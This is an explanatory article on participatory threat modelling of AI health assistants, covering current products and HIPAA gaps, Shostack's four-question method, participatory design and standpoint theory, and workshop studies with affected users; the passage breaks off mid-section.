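# Participatory threat modelling of AI health assistants by affected users

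## AI health assistants, threat modelling and the question of who does it

An AI health assistant is a conversational AI product that people consult about their own or someone else's health, often after connecting medical records or smartwatch data. Threat modelling is a computer security practice that involves systematically listing what could go wrong with a system, for whom and how, in order to prevent it. Companies usually give this job to trained analysts who specialise in security, privacy, medicine or AI. In participatory threat modelling, the people who use the system or live with its effects define the threats themselves, usually in workshops.

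### What the assistants do now

People were asking general chatbots about their health before anyone sold dedicated products. OpenAI counted 230 million people a week doing so on ChatGPT at the start of 2026. Five companies then released such products within three months. *The health AI agent rush*, a legal comparison by Christakis from April 2026, lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare in early January, Amazon's Health AI later that month, and Microsoft's Copilot Health and Perplexity Health in March. All five connect to electronic health records through an intermediary and take in data from wearables, and at the time they were available only in the United States.

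Among Americans who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Google's Gemini, the next most popular, according to a January 2026 survey in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. ChatGPT's health product began as a separate space for a limited group, and OpenAI promised in its January announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, that health information would never flow back into ordinary chats. The company dropped that separation when it opened the product to US adults on 23 July, under the name Health in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of the early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate space. ChatGPT can now draw on connected health data in any conversation, for instance to pick a restaurant that suits an allergy.

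OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November, describes the current features. Users can connect Apple Health, its Android counterpart Health Connect, the patient portals of many US hospitals, the clinic chain One Medical and the testing company Function Health. They can also add their conditions, medications and family history. ChatGPT explains lab results, compares them with earlier ones, and sends unprompted updates when a new record arrives or a trend changes. If memory is on, it stores facts from health conversations and uses them in later ones, though it does not create memories directly from the synced records.

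Two of the July protections have since become weaker, so a threat model of the July product would already be out of date. At launch, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records. The default is now "Allow low-risk actions". The settings menu runs from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions" and lists this option after "Allow read actions", so ChatGPT probably no longer asks before reading the records. OpenAI had also promised in July not to train its models on conversations that used connected data, whatever the user's settings. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, it may use those conversations to improve its models unless the user has switched this off. It still does not use the synced records for training or advertising.

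Copilot Health is still a preview for Microsoft 365 subscribers. According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, it keeps health conversations for 18 months by default, separate from other Copilot chats, and reads connected records when needed without storing them. Amazon's assistant can book appointments, handle prescription renewals and take account of health purchases on Amazon, such as vitamins or a blood pressure monitor. Anthropic lets paying Claude subscribers in the US connect lab results, health records and phone health data. In May Google turned the Fitbit app into Google Health, which combines wearable data with medical records and offers a paid AI coach. Google promises in *A new era for your health and wellness* (2026) that users will soon be able to share their data with friends, family and doctors.

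The best-known danger of AI health assistants is a wrong answer. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, warning of false, misleading and biased information, according to TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026). Harms from the information an assistant holds about people get less attention.

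### The data, and why HIPAA rarely covers them

According to OpenAI's notice, for example, the company may hold medical records, test results, prescriptions and vital signs, as well as anything the user types about symptoms, medicines, care they are seeking and their family's health history. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, argue that the combination matters more than any single item. Data collected over a long period from several sources can be used to build a detailed profile of a person, and it makes re-identifying someone easier after a company has removed their name.

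The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA, does not protect all this, though many Americans would expect it to. It applies based on who holds the data, whatever the data are about. It binds health care providers, health plans and claims clearinghouses, which the law calls "covered entities", and the contractors that handle data for them, which it calls "business associates". Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that the US has no general privacy law to fill the gap, so each company sets its own rules.

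The effect is easiest to see with a single lab result. While it sits in a hospital's system, HIPAA protects it. The patient then asks the hospital to send it to an app that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. According to guidance from HHS, the US health department, HIPAA no longer applies to the copy that the app receives, and the hospital bears no liability if the app later suffers a breach. Generally the hospital cannot refuse the request either, even if it knows that the app stores data unencrypted. (HHS adds that a 2020 court order limits parts of this guidance.)

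OpenAI offers no business associate agreement for its consumer product, and Microsoft tells Copilot users that HIPAA does not apply to most products of this kind. Amazon, by contrast, says that Health AI works inside a HIPAA-compliant environment, but Christakis counts none of the five consumer products as a covered entity. The two positions are hard to reconcile fully, though Amazon's assistant relies on One Medical, a clinic chain, which is the kind of organisation that HIPAA binds.

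*Health Care Without the Hospital*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that other law still applies to both ChatGPT Health and Claude, and OpenAI's notice refers to consumer health data laws in Washington state and Nevada. Users still depend mostly on the company's own terms. OpenAI says it does not sell personal data, but it reserves the right to share the data with service providers and to disclose it in a business transaction, to meet a legal obligation or to protect the company's rights and property. A company can also change its terms, as the November notice showed.

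### An invented household

Ruth and her assistant are invented, but each of the assistant's features exists in some real product. Ruth is 38 and lives with her husband and teenage son. The assistant has memory switched on, and she has connected it to her hospital records and her watch. She mostly uses it on the family tablet, which stays signed in to her account. Her mother, who lives in another town, has ovarian cancer. Ruth has uploaded a letter from her mother's oncologist and asked what to expect, and late one night she asked whether the disease runs in families.

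Ruth is an *affected user* because she uses the assistant and would bear the harm if it failed or leaked. Her mother, who has never opened the product and agreed to nothing, is a *bystander*, someone whose information another person has given to the assistant. OpenAI tells customers on a help page to connect only their own records and to use a separate account or a closed-off project for anyone else's information, but this protects a bystander only if the user has read the page.

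*Sensitive inference* means working out something private from information that does not state it. If Ruth's resting heart rate has gone up, her sleep has changed and she has asked what helps with nausea, software could infer that she is pregnant, which she has told nobody. *Third-party disclosure* means that health information reaches anyone other than the user and the provider, such as a partner, an employer, an insurer, an advertiser or a court. If Ruth's son asks the tablet for dinner ideas and gets a list of meals that are safe in pregnancy, the assistant has both inferred the pregnancy and disclosed it. Either can also happen alone. The guess about the pregnancy might never leave the provider's servers, and disclosing the oncologist's letter could embarrass someone without any inference.

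### Four questions, and who asks them

"Threat model" has two senses. In the older sense, it means an assumed attacker, so "somebody on the same network" is a complete threat model. In the other, it means a detailed account of possible harms to a particular system, usually with diagrams and remedies. Threat modelling produces the second kind. The usual industry methods are based on four questions that the security engineer Adam Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014, in work that Microsoft funded. Shostack explains his wording of each question in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

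"What are we working on?" comes first. Teams often answer it with a data-flow diagram, a drawing of where information comes from, where it goes and where it rests. The developer guide Stellar's *How do we model threats?* adds that the team should mark each place where the design takes something on trust. For Ruth's assistant a simple version, set out as a table, might look like this:

| Flow | What moves | What the design takes on trust |
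|---|---|---|
| Watch to assistant | Heart rate, sleep, activity | Ruth is the one wearing the watch |
| Hospital to linking company to assistant | Diagnoses, results, prescriptions | The linking company is secure and matches the right patient |
| Tablet to assistant | Questions, uploaded letters | Ruth is typing, and about herself |
| Stored memory to later chats | Facts from earlier conversations | Ruth wants the fact to come up again |
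| Assistant to tablet | Answers, alerts | Ruth is reading |
| Provider to vendors, other apps, authorities | Whatever the terms and the law allow | Ruth would expect the recipient to have it |

To answer "What can go wrong?", the team goes through the flows and asks how each assumption could fail. Shostack kept the wording plain so that people with no security training could answer, though professionals often add a checklist, such as STRIDE for security or LINDDUN for privacy. The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" The provider could mitigate the dinner problem by asking for a PIN before using health data, eliminate it by keeping health data out of ordinary chats, accept the risk, or transfer the risk to someone else. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers both whether the team found and fixed real problems and whether the effort was worth it.

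Shostack chose the word "we" over "you" to make threat modelling more collaborative within a development team. Some ten years later, in *Who Are “We”?* (January 2025), he conceded that the choice had ignored power. His methods suited Microsoft's engineers, who could read the source code and talk to the people making decisions. People affected by a product can usually do neither. He gives the example of a smart lock whose owner has an abusive partner with the same administrator password. Standard methods assume that the administrator is trustworthy, so they don't help the designer or the owner think the problem through. Ruth's signed-in tablet is a much milder case of the same problem. Shostack proposes that outsiders ask different questions, namely what "they" have delivered, how it will hurt "us", whether self-protection is possible, and whether to use the product at all. He says that these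 questions still need usability testing.

Participatory threat modelling is a kind of human-centred threat modelling, which *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) defines as identifying how individuals or communities "perceive, navigate, and manage risks to themselves". A researcher can do human-centred threat modelling by interviewing people and then writing the list of threats alone, but in the participatory kind, the participants decide what belongs on the list.

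### Red teaming, user testing and consultation

Threat modelling is easily confused with red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system to make it fail or produce harmful output. Red teaming needs something to attack and finds particular failures, whereas a threat model can start from a design before anyone has built it. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* draws a similar contrast with penetration testing, in which security specialists try to break into a system, and which tends to turn up scattered issues. OpenAI runs red-team exercises on connected health data, and its safeguards include a check before ChatGPT shares such data through another app, as when it sends a training plan to the user's running partner. Somebody first had to identify that kind of sharing as a danger, which is threat modelling whether or not anyone wrote it down.

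User testing measures whether a product works for the people who use it. For example, 70% of health conversations happened outside the dedicated space, and OpenAI reasonably concluded that the space was an unnecessary step. But the space had also kept health data out of unrelated conversations. Counting where people typed their questions does not show who else might read the answers.

In a consultation, people give their views on a plan or a set of issues that the organiser has already chosen. A patient panel might spend an hour on the wording of a consent screen and approve it without anyone having a reason to mention a shared tablet. Participants in a threat modelling workshop can bring up the tablet because they define the problem themselves.

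### What is in dispute

Ruth knows who picks up the tablet and which relative would be hurt to learn of the diagnosis from a screen. A trained analyst is more likely to ask about the linking company that carries her hospital records, or to suspect an *upstream failure*, a fault, not visible in a system's answers, in how the system is built, trained or supplied with data. Ruth may also be wrong about her legal protection. Liu and Liu warn that users can take a chatbot's sympathetic manner as a sign of legal confidentiality, and someone who believes HIPAA covers the conversation has little reason to list a court order as a threat.

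So each group could plausibly produce *unique findings*, valid harms that one group names and the other does not. The direct way to find out how many there are, and of what kind, would be to give the same health assistant to both groups and compare their lists. No known study has done this. The evidence comes mostly from closely related studies, which looked at other technologies or other AI systems in medicine, or asked only one of the groups. The questions are whether affected users name valid harms that trained analysts miss and, if so, which ones.

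## Why affected people might see threats that designers do not

Scandinavian trade unions were examining computer systems for dangers to their members long before threat modelling workshops existed. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research on the planning and control systems that employers were bringing into factories. According to *Designing Democracy*, a history of a later project, the union worked with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had come from defence research and had moved left politically under the influence of the social movements of the 1960s.

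Under the first, conventional plan, two researchers and two union staff would carry out the studies, and local unions at four workplaces would serve as reference groups. Pelle Ehn recalls in *Scandinavian Design* that this plan failed because the union members could not apply the findings in their daily work. The local unions then chose the problems, and the researchers assisted. Groups of workers met at least twice a week and always began with a problem that everyone at the plant knew. Their work led to a national agreement in 1975 that required managers to tell shop stewards, in language that nonspecialists could follow, about planned computer systems before decisions took effect.

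Ehn worked on the Swedish successor, DEMOS, which at one site came close to threat modelling. Management at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro was introducing a planning system that split repair jobs into steps as small as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. At first the local union asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings. The discussions that followed turned to a larger danger, that the system could take the skill out of the work. The union ran its own investigation and reported missing tools and spare parts, draughts, and working positions that damaged people's health. Repair workers later designed a different way of organising the work, and they clearly knew the shop floor, because their design needed only minor adjustments after a technical specialist reviewed it.

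### Two arguments for taking part

Ehn gives a political reason for involving workers in design, that people should have a say in decisions about their own working lives, and a practical one, that skilled users know things designers need. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) find the same split in current work on AI and call the two motivations normative and instrumentalist.

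Under the political argument, Ruth would have just as much right to be asked even if the analyst had already listed every threat she named. Only the practical argument implies that her list should contain something new. The two arguments are easy to conflate. *Co-operative Design*, Bødker and Ehn's look back at the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, says the aim was to give users a voice, "thus enhancing the quality of the resulting system". The claim that giving users a voice improves the system is empirical, and it could be false in a particular case without weakening their right to a voice.

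The best evidence for the practical argument comes from UTOPIA, a project in which Nordic graphic workers' unions and researchers designed software for laying out newspaper pages, starting in 1981. The typographers had a great deal of *tacit knowledge*, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Ehn uses the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's contrast between knowing the height of Mont Blanc and knowing how a clarinet sounds. The typographers could list the steps in making up a page, but they had to demonstrate how to handle the knife and could explain good layout only through examples.

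Interviews and diagrams of information flows therefore worked badly, while mock-ups worked much better. One mock-up was an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer", at a time when such printers existed only in research laboratories. It reminded the typographers of their old proof machine, so they could imagine working with it. At a mock workstation, a typographer could say that the screen was too small for a double-page spread and crop a picture to show what he meant.

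Ehn was writing about the design of tools, so any lesson for finding threats is an inference. One likely lesson is that a data-flow diagram is a poor way to draw out what users know. Another is that users may miss some threats because, as Ehn says, they "lack insight into new technical possibilities". The designers had to supply the idea of the laser printer. Similarly, Ruth is unlikely to worry that software could infer a pregnancy from her heart rate if she does not know this is possible. The typographers also had years of training in a craft. A person who has managed diabetes for 20 years may have comparable experience, but someone who asked a chatbot about a rash last week does not.

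### Situated knowledge and standpoint theory

Feminist philosophers of science developed a more general account, in which what people know depends on their social position. Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, attacks what she calls the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. She argues that all knowledge is *situated*, meaning that people have it because of their position and experience. She also rejects relativism, the view that every view is equally good, as another god trick, because relativists claim to be everywhere equally. Objectivity, in her account, requires people to acknowledge where they are looking from and to answer for what they see.

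A data-flow diagram reflects the viewpoint of whoever draws it, though it can easily look like a view from nowhere. A designer who lives alone, for example, may not think to ask whether Ruth is the person reading the tablet. Haraway sees good reason to trust views "from below", because people with less power are more likely to notice when someone is claiming to see everything. But she adds that these positions are not "innocent", warns against romanticising them, and says that seeing from below is hard to learn even for the people who occupy them.

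Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, gives a reason to start from the lives of marginalised people. When different scientists repeat an experiment, values that differ between them tend to show up as differences in the results, but values they all share do not, so the usual methods cannot remove them. Harding does not discuss security, but the argument applies well to threat modelling. A second engineer who checks a threat model will catch some of the first one's oversights, but not an assumption they share, such as that only one person uses each account.

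Harding, drawing on the sociologist Dorothy Smith, argues that women do most of the work of looking after bodies, including those of children, old people and the sick, and that the better they do it, the less men notice it as work. A designer who has never done this work might build a health assistant that assumes each user manages only their own records. Ruth's upload of her mother's letter would look like misuse to that designer, even though many carers would consider it routine.

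Harding argues that marginalised lives supply "the scientific problems and the research agendas", while the solutions may lie elsewhere, including in the activities of people who make policy. Ruth might ask whether her employer could ever see her records, and a lawyer or an engineer might have to answer. Harding also thinks that anyone can start an analysis from a marginalised life, as Hegel did when he analysed the relation between master and slave from the slave's side without having been a slave. By the same reasoning, an analyst who had learned to start from Ruth's life might think to ask about her employer without consulting her.

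It is less clear that standpoint theory covers affected users in general. The theory concerns social hierarchies such as gender, race and class, and many people who use health assistants are well placed in all of them. These users have little power over the company that runs the product, but calling that a marginal position in Harding's sense stretches the theory. *Reconfigure* (Slupska and Dawson Duckworth, 2021), which piloted participatory threat modelling for personal cybersecurity, does draw on feminist standpoint theory.

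### Seeing more, or seeing different things

Standpoint theory's weak claim is that people in different positions notice different things. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, calls this the situated knowledge thesis. The strong claim, which she calls the inversion thesis, is that disadvantaged people see more, at least about the arrangements that disadvantage them. She suggests asking a woman who works in a philosophy department whether it is sexist. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, gives the example of a contractor hired to make a city block accessible, who may be worse placed to judge its accessibility than someone who lives with a disability.

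According to Tilton, standpoint theorists widely reject the claim that marginalised people automatically know better, partly because it cannot explain why some oppressed people sincerely accept the ideas that oppress them. Critics sometimes attack this claim, which is much cruder than the one standpoint theorists make.

The strong claim appears in current work on AI and health. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) proposes that the design of AI should begin with the experiences of minoritised communities, which it describes as the standpoint from which AI's harms "become most visible". The researchers held eight sessions in the Netherlands with 13 women and non-binary people of colour and five municipal policy workers. The sessions illustrated the method but did not test whether other people would have seen less, so the strong claim is a premise of the work rather than a result.

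The two claims imply different things about the threats each group will list, although none of these authors draws this contrast. If the weak claim is true, affected users and analysts should each find some threats that the other misses. If the strong claim is true, users should also have the fuller or more accurate list of threats that arise from their own disadvantage. The case for holding workshops depends only on the weak claim.

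Toole and Tilton also argue, against some other standpoint theorists, that members of dominant groups can achieve a *standpoint*, a critical understanding of how power shapes what people know. Toole separates a standpoint from the advantages of a social position. People achieve it through consciousness-raising, which Toole compares to the training that produces an expert. Tilton argues that denying that members of dominant groups can do this gives the powerful "an excuse for ignorance and silence". If the two are right, analysts could learn to see much of what affected users see. Users would then find threats that analysts miss because of how analysts currently work, and better training could make such findings rarer.

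### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

A well-known case of lay expertise comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated upland pastures. The government restricted the movement and sale of lambs. Official advice relied on research into lowland clay soils, but the hill soils were mostly acidic and rich in organic matter, so radioactive caesium could stay mobile and pass from the grass into the sheep for years. By late July the government had made the restrictions indefinite, and hill farmers faced ruin.

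In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne studied how sheep farmers responded to scientists. In one episode, scientists designed a field experiment that confined sheep to test plots. The farmers advised that penned sheep would reveal little about sheep that roam a hillside, but the scientists ignored them. Wynne concluded more broadly that whether people believe scientific advice depends on trust, which depends on their social relationships and identities.

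A sceptical review, Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, questioned the idea that farmers and scientists were defending their social identities, but accepted that the scientists had misunderstood the sheep. This misunderstanding matters here because the farmers knew a fact about local conditions that undermined the experiment, and the specialists did not. The farmers' experience would not have exposed the error about soil, because working with sheep does not teach anyone how caesium behaves in clay. Similarly, years of using a health assistant would not reveal a fault in its training data.

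### Four mechanisms

The cases and theories suggest four mechanisms that could help affected users see threats that designers miss. None of them is about health assistants, so the predictions about particular threats are inferences.

Knowledge of the *setting of use*, such as what Ruth knows about the family tablet, has the best support, because both the typographers and the farmers had it. Users should therefore be good at naming threats from shared devices, carers typing on someone else's behalf, or alerts that appear at the wrong moment. Analysts could learn some of this by visiting homes, as UTOPIA's designers visited workplaces, but homes vary a great deal.

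Affected users may also know the likely adversary. Some standpoint theorists argue that oppressed people have to learn to anticipate others' moves, sometimes to survive. The owner of Shostack's smart lock knows what the abusive partner has tried before. Similarly, a user of a health assistant might know that a manager counts sick days, or that an aunt reads other people's messages. This advantage probably doesn't extend to adversaries the user doesn't know. Most users have never dealt with a data thief or a lawyer seeking their chat history, but some analysts do so for a living.

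*Past harm* gives people evidence of threats. Toole argues that marginalised people tend to have more evidence about oppression because they experience it, and the same could hold for privacy. Somebody who lost a job after an employer learned of a diagnosis knows that the information reached the employer, and may know how. But people learn only from harms they notice. If an insurer turned down an applicant because of an inference from watch data, the applicant might never learn why. Past harm should therefore help users identify disclosures within a family or workplace more than hidden inferences.

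People who would suffer a harm also have a *reason to care*. Tilton lists stronger incentives to look for evidence among the possible advantages of a marginalised position. Even two people who know the same facts could write different lists of threats, because the one who would be harmed by an omission keeps thinking for longer. The incentive weakens when somebody else would be harmed. Ruth has less at stake in the oncologist's letter than her mother does, so a workshop made up only of users might do badly at finding threats to bystanders. A person who relies on the assistant every day may also prefer not to think about what it stores.

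### When experience is not expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans object to reading the Cumbrian case as evidence that the public simply knew better than the scientists. They separate expertise from political rights, much as the two Scandinavian arguments do, and divide expertise into two main types. People with *contributory expertise* know enough to contribute to the work of a field, while those with *interactional expertise* know enough to talk competently with contributors.

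On this view, the farmers deserved to be heard about sheep because they were specialists in hill farming, even without certificates. A shopkeeper in the same valley might have been just as worried about the fallout but would have had no such claim. In their later summary, Collins and Evans say they were challenging the belief, then dominant in their field, that giving ordinary citizens more rights and scientists less influence would solve the problems of using science in policy. Their theory supports more public involvement in some cases and less in others.

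This is a serious difficulty for the broad claim that affected people see more. Being affected by a health assistant does not in itself give someone knowledge of it. Ruth may be an expert on her household and quite possibly on her own body, but nothing in her experience bears on whether the company that carries her hospital records stores them securely. The objection also matters for choosing participants. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* notes that social position can stand in for whatever produces an advantage when that can't be observed directly. So an organiser who can find people whose health information has already leaked should probably recruit them for that experience rather than settle for a sample balanced by age and sex.

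Wynne (2008) rejects this account, counting Collins and Evans among the critics who misread him and asking whether the issue is knowledge and expertise or people's concerns and meanings. An analyst of a health assistant could know exactly where the oncologist's letter goes, who can open it and when the company will delete it, and still not know whether Ruth's mother would feel betrayed. If she would, she is helping to define what counts as a harm, which no expertise in data security can do for her. Wynne's reply supports a role for affected people even where they lack technical knowledge, but it does not show that they are good at predicting a leak.

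### Harms that people have stopped noticing

People can also grow so used to a harm that they stop mentioning it. Ehn quotes Wittgenstein's remark that the most important aspects of things are "hidden because of their simplicity and familiarity". Citing the philosopher Lidal Dror, Toole concedes that marginalised people may suffer from false consciousness or have motives not to see their situation clearly. Haraway denies that people have direct access even to themselves.

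The objection could undermine the mechanisms that seem most promising. A woman whose husband has always read her phone knows the adversary and the setting better than any analyst could, but she may not list him as a threat, because she sees this as a normal part of their marriage. Someone who has clicked through hundreds of consent screens may no longer think of wide data sharing as something that could "go wrong". If habit has this effect, users should name sudden or unusual harms more readily than constant ones. This prediction also goes beyond what the theorists state.

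Defenders have two replies. One, from Toole, is that oppressed people tend to have more relevant evidence and stronger motives, even if some of them notice less than an attentive outsider would. This is reasonable, but it offers little reassurance to the organiser of a workshop with eight participants, several of whom may have stopped noticing the same thing.

The other reply is that people can learn to notice what habit has led them to overlook. Consciousness-raising is meant to help them do this by letting them compare experiences and ask what produced them. Ehn takes from the playwright Bertolt Brecht the idea of presenting a familiar practice in an unfamiliar light, and uses mock-ups to do it. A woman might look at her own marriage differently after hearing another participant say that a husband who reads his wife's phone is surveilling her.

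This seems to be the better reply, but if it is right, just asking affected people is often not enough, and the threats they name depend partly on who else is in the room and what examples and objects are there. At Örebro, discussions with researchers expanded the union's question about timings into an inquiry into deskilling. An analyst who sat through the same discussions might have reached the same conclusion, so when a workshop produces a new threat, the result alone does not show how much came from the participants' experience and how much from the help they received.

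## How participatory threat modelling is done and what it has found

Participatory threat modelling grew out of a gap in research on smart homes. Słupska's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Safer (Cyber)Spaces* (2022), describes a review of the attackers considered in 40 security papers on smart-home devices. Sixteen of the papers named attackers, 29 in total, including burglars, remote hackers and an arsonist. None named an abusive partner or relative. Seven of the attackers were insiders, meaning employees of the company that sold or ran the device.

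The paper that came closest analysed the August smart lock, which people open with a phone. In one scenario, Alice makes Bob a co-owner of the lock and later revokes his access while she is away from home. If Bob has put his phone in airplane mode, the change does not reach the lock, and he can let himself in until Alice comes back within Bluetooth range. The analysts found this flaw but misjudged who might exploit it. They played it down because, they argued, Alice should share ownership only with people she trusts "immensely". Słupska replies that people who once trusted each other that much can become enemies when a relationship ends.

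The review has two limits. Twenty-four of the papers named no attacker at all, so their failure to mention partners doesn't show that they overlooked partners in particular. The review also dates from 2019, before much of the research on technology and domestic abuse.

### A threat model for intimate partner violence

Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, tried to fill the gap by looking at risks to people instead of risks to systems. They kept Shostack's four questions and used a smart lock as their example, but assumed that the attacker is or was close to the victim. Such an attacker often knows the victim's habits and passwords and can do a lot of damage through a product's ordinary menus. They list five common threats. They were not writing about health, so the right-hand column below is an extrapolation.

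| Threat | What the abuser does | Possible form in a health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership-based access | Uses an owner's powers over a device or account to track the victim or lock them out | Sets up the family's account and reads everyone's questions |
| Account or device compromise | Guesses the victim's password or forces them to reveal it | Reads old chats about contraception or injuries |
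| Harmful messages | Contacts the victim, or their friends, family or employer, without consent | Uses a sharing feature to send results to relatives |
| Exposure of information | Posts private material or threatens to | Threatens to tell an employer about a diagnosis |
| Gaslighting | Uses a device's functions to make the victim doubt their own mind | Edits the assistant's memory so that it mentions an illness the victim does not have |

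Remedies can backfire. If the victim removes the abuser's account from the lock, the abuser may become violent. An abuser can also use many protective features against the victim. A designer who knows only the device can't tell which of these harms is more likely in a given home.

Slupska and Tanczer built their threat model without a workshop, taking the threats from earlier studies of survivors and support organisations. This fits Toole's and Tilton's view that people can learn to see from a position they do not occupy, although other researchers had to ask the survivors first. Slupska was not satisfied with the result. The researchers still had the final word on what could go wrong, and because they started from a lock, most of their remedies were changes to the lock. Slupska's next project addressed the question "who gets to define threats in the first place?"

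### The workshop, step by step

For *Participatory Threat Modelling* (2021), Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues held eight workshops, four in person in the UK and the rest online after the pandemic began. Each had 10 to 12 participants, for a total of about 90. The organisers recruited through noticeboards, social media and newsletters, and told people they needed no expertise beyond their own experience of life online. For some workshops they worked with activist and community groups, including one for victims of image-based abuse.

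The threat modelling followed the introductions and consisted of three questions, whose wording Slupska and Dawson Duckworth give. The organisers first asked participants which parts of their digital presence they most wanted to protect. They then asked what made participants feel threatened online, and whether they could remember the last time they felt unsafe. Finally, they asked which parts of their digital security participants would like to improve.

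A security professional would recognise the sequence of assets, threats and mitigations, but the organisers used no diagram and did not limit the discussion to one product. They also asked for feelings and memories, which anyone can describe without knowing how a system works.

Participants typed their answers anonymously on their own devices, and the answers appeared on a shared screen for others to react to. They could also speak in a recorded focus group, or join in without giving the researchers any data.

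In the next stage, volunteers sat with participants, pointed them to online guides and helped them change their settings or try new tools. The organisers asked volunteers to start from what each participant wanted to improve, to admit when they did not know something, and to avoid "techsplaining", or explaining things to show off. This stage comes from *action research*, in which researchers and participants try to fix a problem together and learn from the attempt. Many participants did not have time to both identify threats and deal with them.

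Each workshop ended with a general discussion in which the organisers asked participants how cybersecurity made them feel, how their experiences of gender, race or class, for example, had shaped their dealings with it, and what tools they wished existed. Some rejected the last question, saying they did not want more technology and that companies and governments should change.

Seven of the eight workshops produced data, which consisted of 419 written responses and four focus groups. The researchers later interviewed seven participants. From the first workshop, the researchers made a codebook of 18 topics and 29 themes. Two researchers then coded each document separately and agreed on the final codes. They found five topics and eight themes that their first analysis had not noted, which suggests that a single workshop would have given incomplete results.

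Participants did not help design the workshops or analyse the answers, so the researchers say the study was not fully participatory. Participants chose what to say, but the researchers decided how to group the answers and which to publish.

### Reputation, employers and a bank

Participants named the usual security threats, such as stolen passwords and attacks on their bank accounts, but they were often more worried about their reputations and about people they knew. One said that public shaming worried them more than theft. Several feared that employers would get hold of old data. A former sex worker said people often told her she could not expect privacy after doing that work. Survivors of image-based abuse described former partners who had posted intimate videos, strangers who kept sharing the links, and websites that refused to take the videos down.

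One trans participant lived in a country that did not let people change their legal name to match their gender identity. Their online bank used the legal name, so each transaction could reveal that they were trans. This could happen without an attacker and with the bank's software working as its designers intended. An analyst using a privacy checklist would probably consider the disclosure of account details, but might not think of a customer's own name as a secret. A health assistant could cause the same harm if it displayed a former name from a hospital record on a screen that other people could see.

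The case also fits the reasons affected users could have an advantage. The participant knew the setting, had a strong reason to care, and met the problem whenever money was exchanged. The case does not show how common such findings are. Slupska and colleagues use words such as "many" and "often" instead of giving counts for particular threats. Their participants also tended to be well educated and fairly comfortable with technology.

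### Migrant domestic workers

For *They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You* (2022), Słupska, Cho and colleagues ran five workshops with 32 migrant domestic workers in the UK, mostly cleaners and nannies in private homes. They recruited participants through Voice of Domestic Workers, a support group run by domestic workers. Marissa Begonia, from the group, helped write the questions and lead the discussions. Participants described threats in four of the workshops. In the fifth, the researchers presented their early analysis, asked for comments and had participants rank the threats.

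Participants ranked government surveillance first, online scams and harassment second, and monitoring by employers third. The researchers had expected employers to come first, because participants dealt with their monitoring every day. Słupska thinks employers ranked low partly because the workers disagreed about cameras. Twelve said that cameras made them uncomfortable, nervous or scared, while seven said that footage could protect them against false accusations. One had tried to escape from an abusive employer, who used the cameras to catch her. The workers had noticed the cameras, so the idea that people stop noticing constant harms may explain none of the low ranking.

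The top-ranked threat included participants' fear that the National Health Service could pass their location and immigration status to the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration. One participant hesitated to take a Covid test because she lived with undocumented people and did not want anyone "coming here to investigate". All the participants had secure immigration status by then, so she was worried about her housemates.

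The study does not establish that taking a test would have led to a visit from an investigator. But a person who avoids a test because she expects disclosure loses some care, even if her record never leaves the health service. A data-flow diagram would not show this harm, because no data moves. Similarly, someone might not ask a health assistant about symptoms for fear of who would see the question.

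The workers also described how one threat made another worse. One said that men threatened to send the police to a woman's home after she turned them down. A scammer or violent partner has more power over a woman who is afraid to report a crime because the police might pass her details to immigration officials. Listing scams, harassment and government surveillance separately would not show these links, and a remedy for one might not help much while the others remained.

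Some workers contributed questions, such as whether employers could legally record workers in their homes. The researchers looked into this and found UK law on it complex and ambiguous. They put what they had learned into a privacy guide for domestic workers and called for clearer law. This fits Harding's suggestion that research questions can come from people's lives even when others investigate them.

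In a later study, *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, Abu-Salma and Such interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK about smart devices that use AI. The researchers expanded the threat model to include the AI features of employers' devices, the data logs that remain on them, and data that move between the employer's household and the worker's own. They also found that opaque arrangements with employment agencies made surveillance worse. These findings came from interviews, so researchers can learn about such threats from affected people without holding a workshop.

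### Young women living alone in China

He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!*, held six online workshops with 33 women aged 18 to 35 who were living alone in mainland China or had previously done so. The workshops had four to seven participants each and lasted about 100 minutes on average.

The moderator first asked participants what a "sense of safety" meant to them when they were home alone, and only later brought up smart homes and generative AI. The researchers could therefore separate the threats participants raised unprompted, mainly about physical safety and surveillance, from those that came up after a prompt. The second group included *deepfakes* (realistic fake images, video or audio of a real person) and privacy violations by smart-home devices.

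Couriers were a major worry. Delivery platforms give them customers' addresses and phone numbers, and a neighbourhood usually has the same courier. One participant had argued with a courier and feared he would come back, since he knew where she lived and that she was alone. The platform was working as intended when it shared her address, as the bank was in the trans participant's case.

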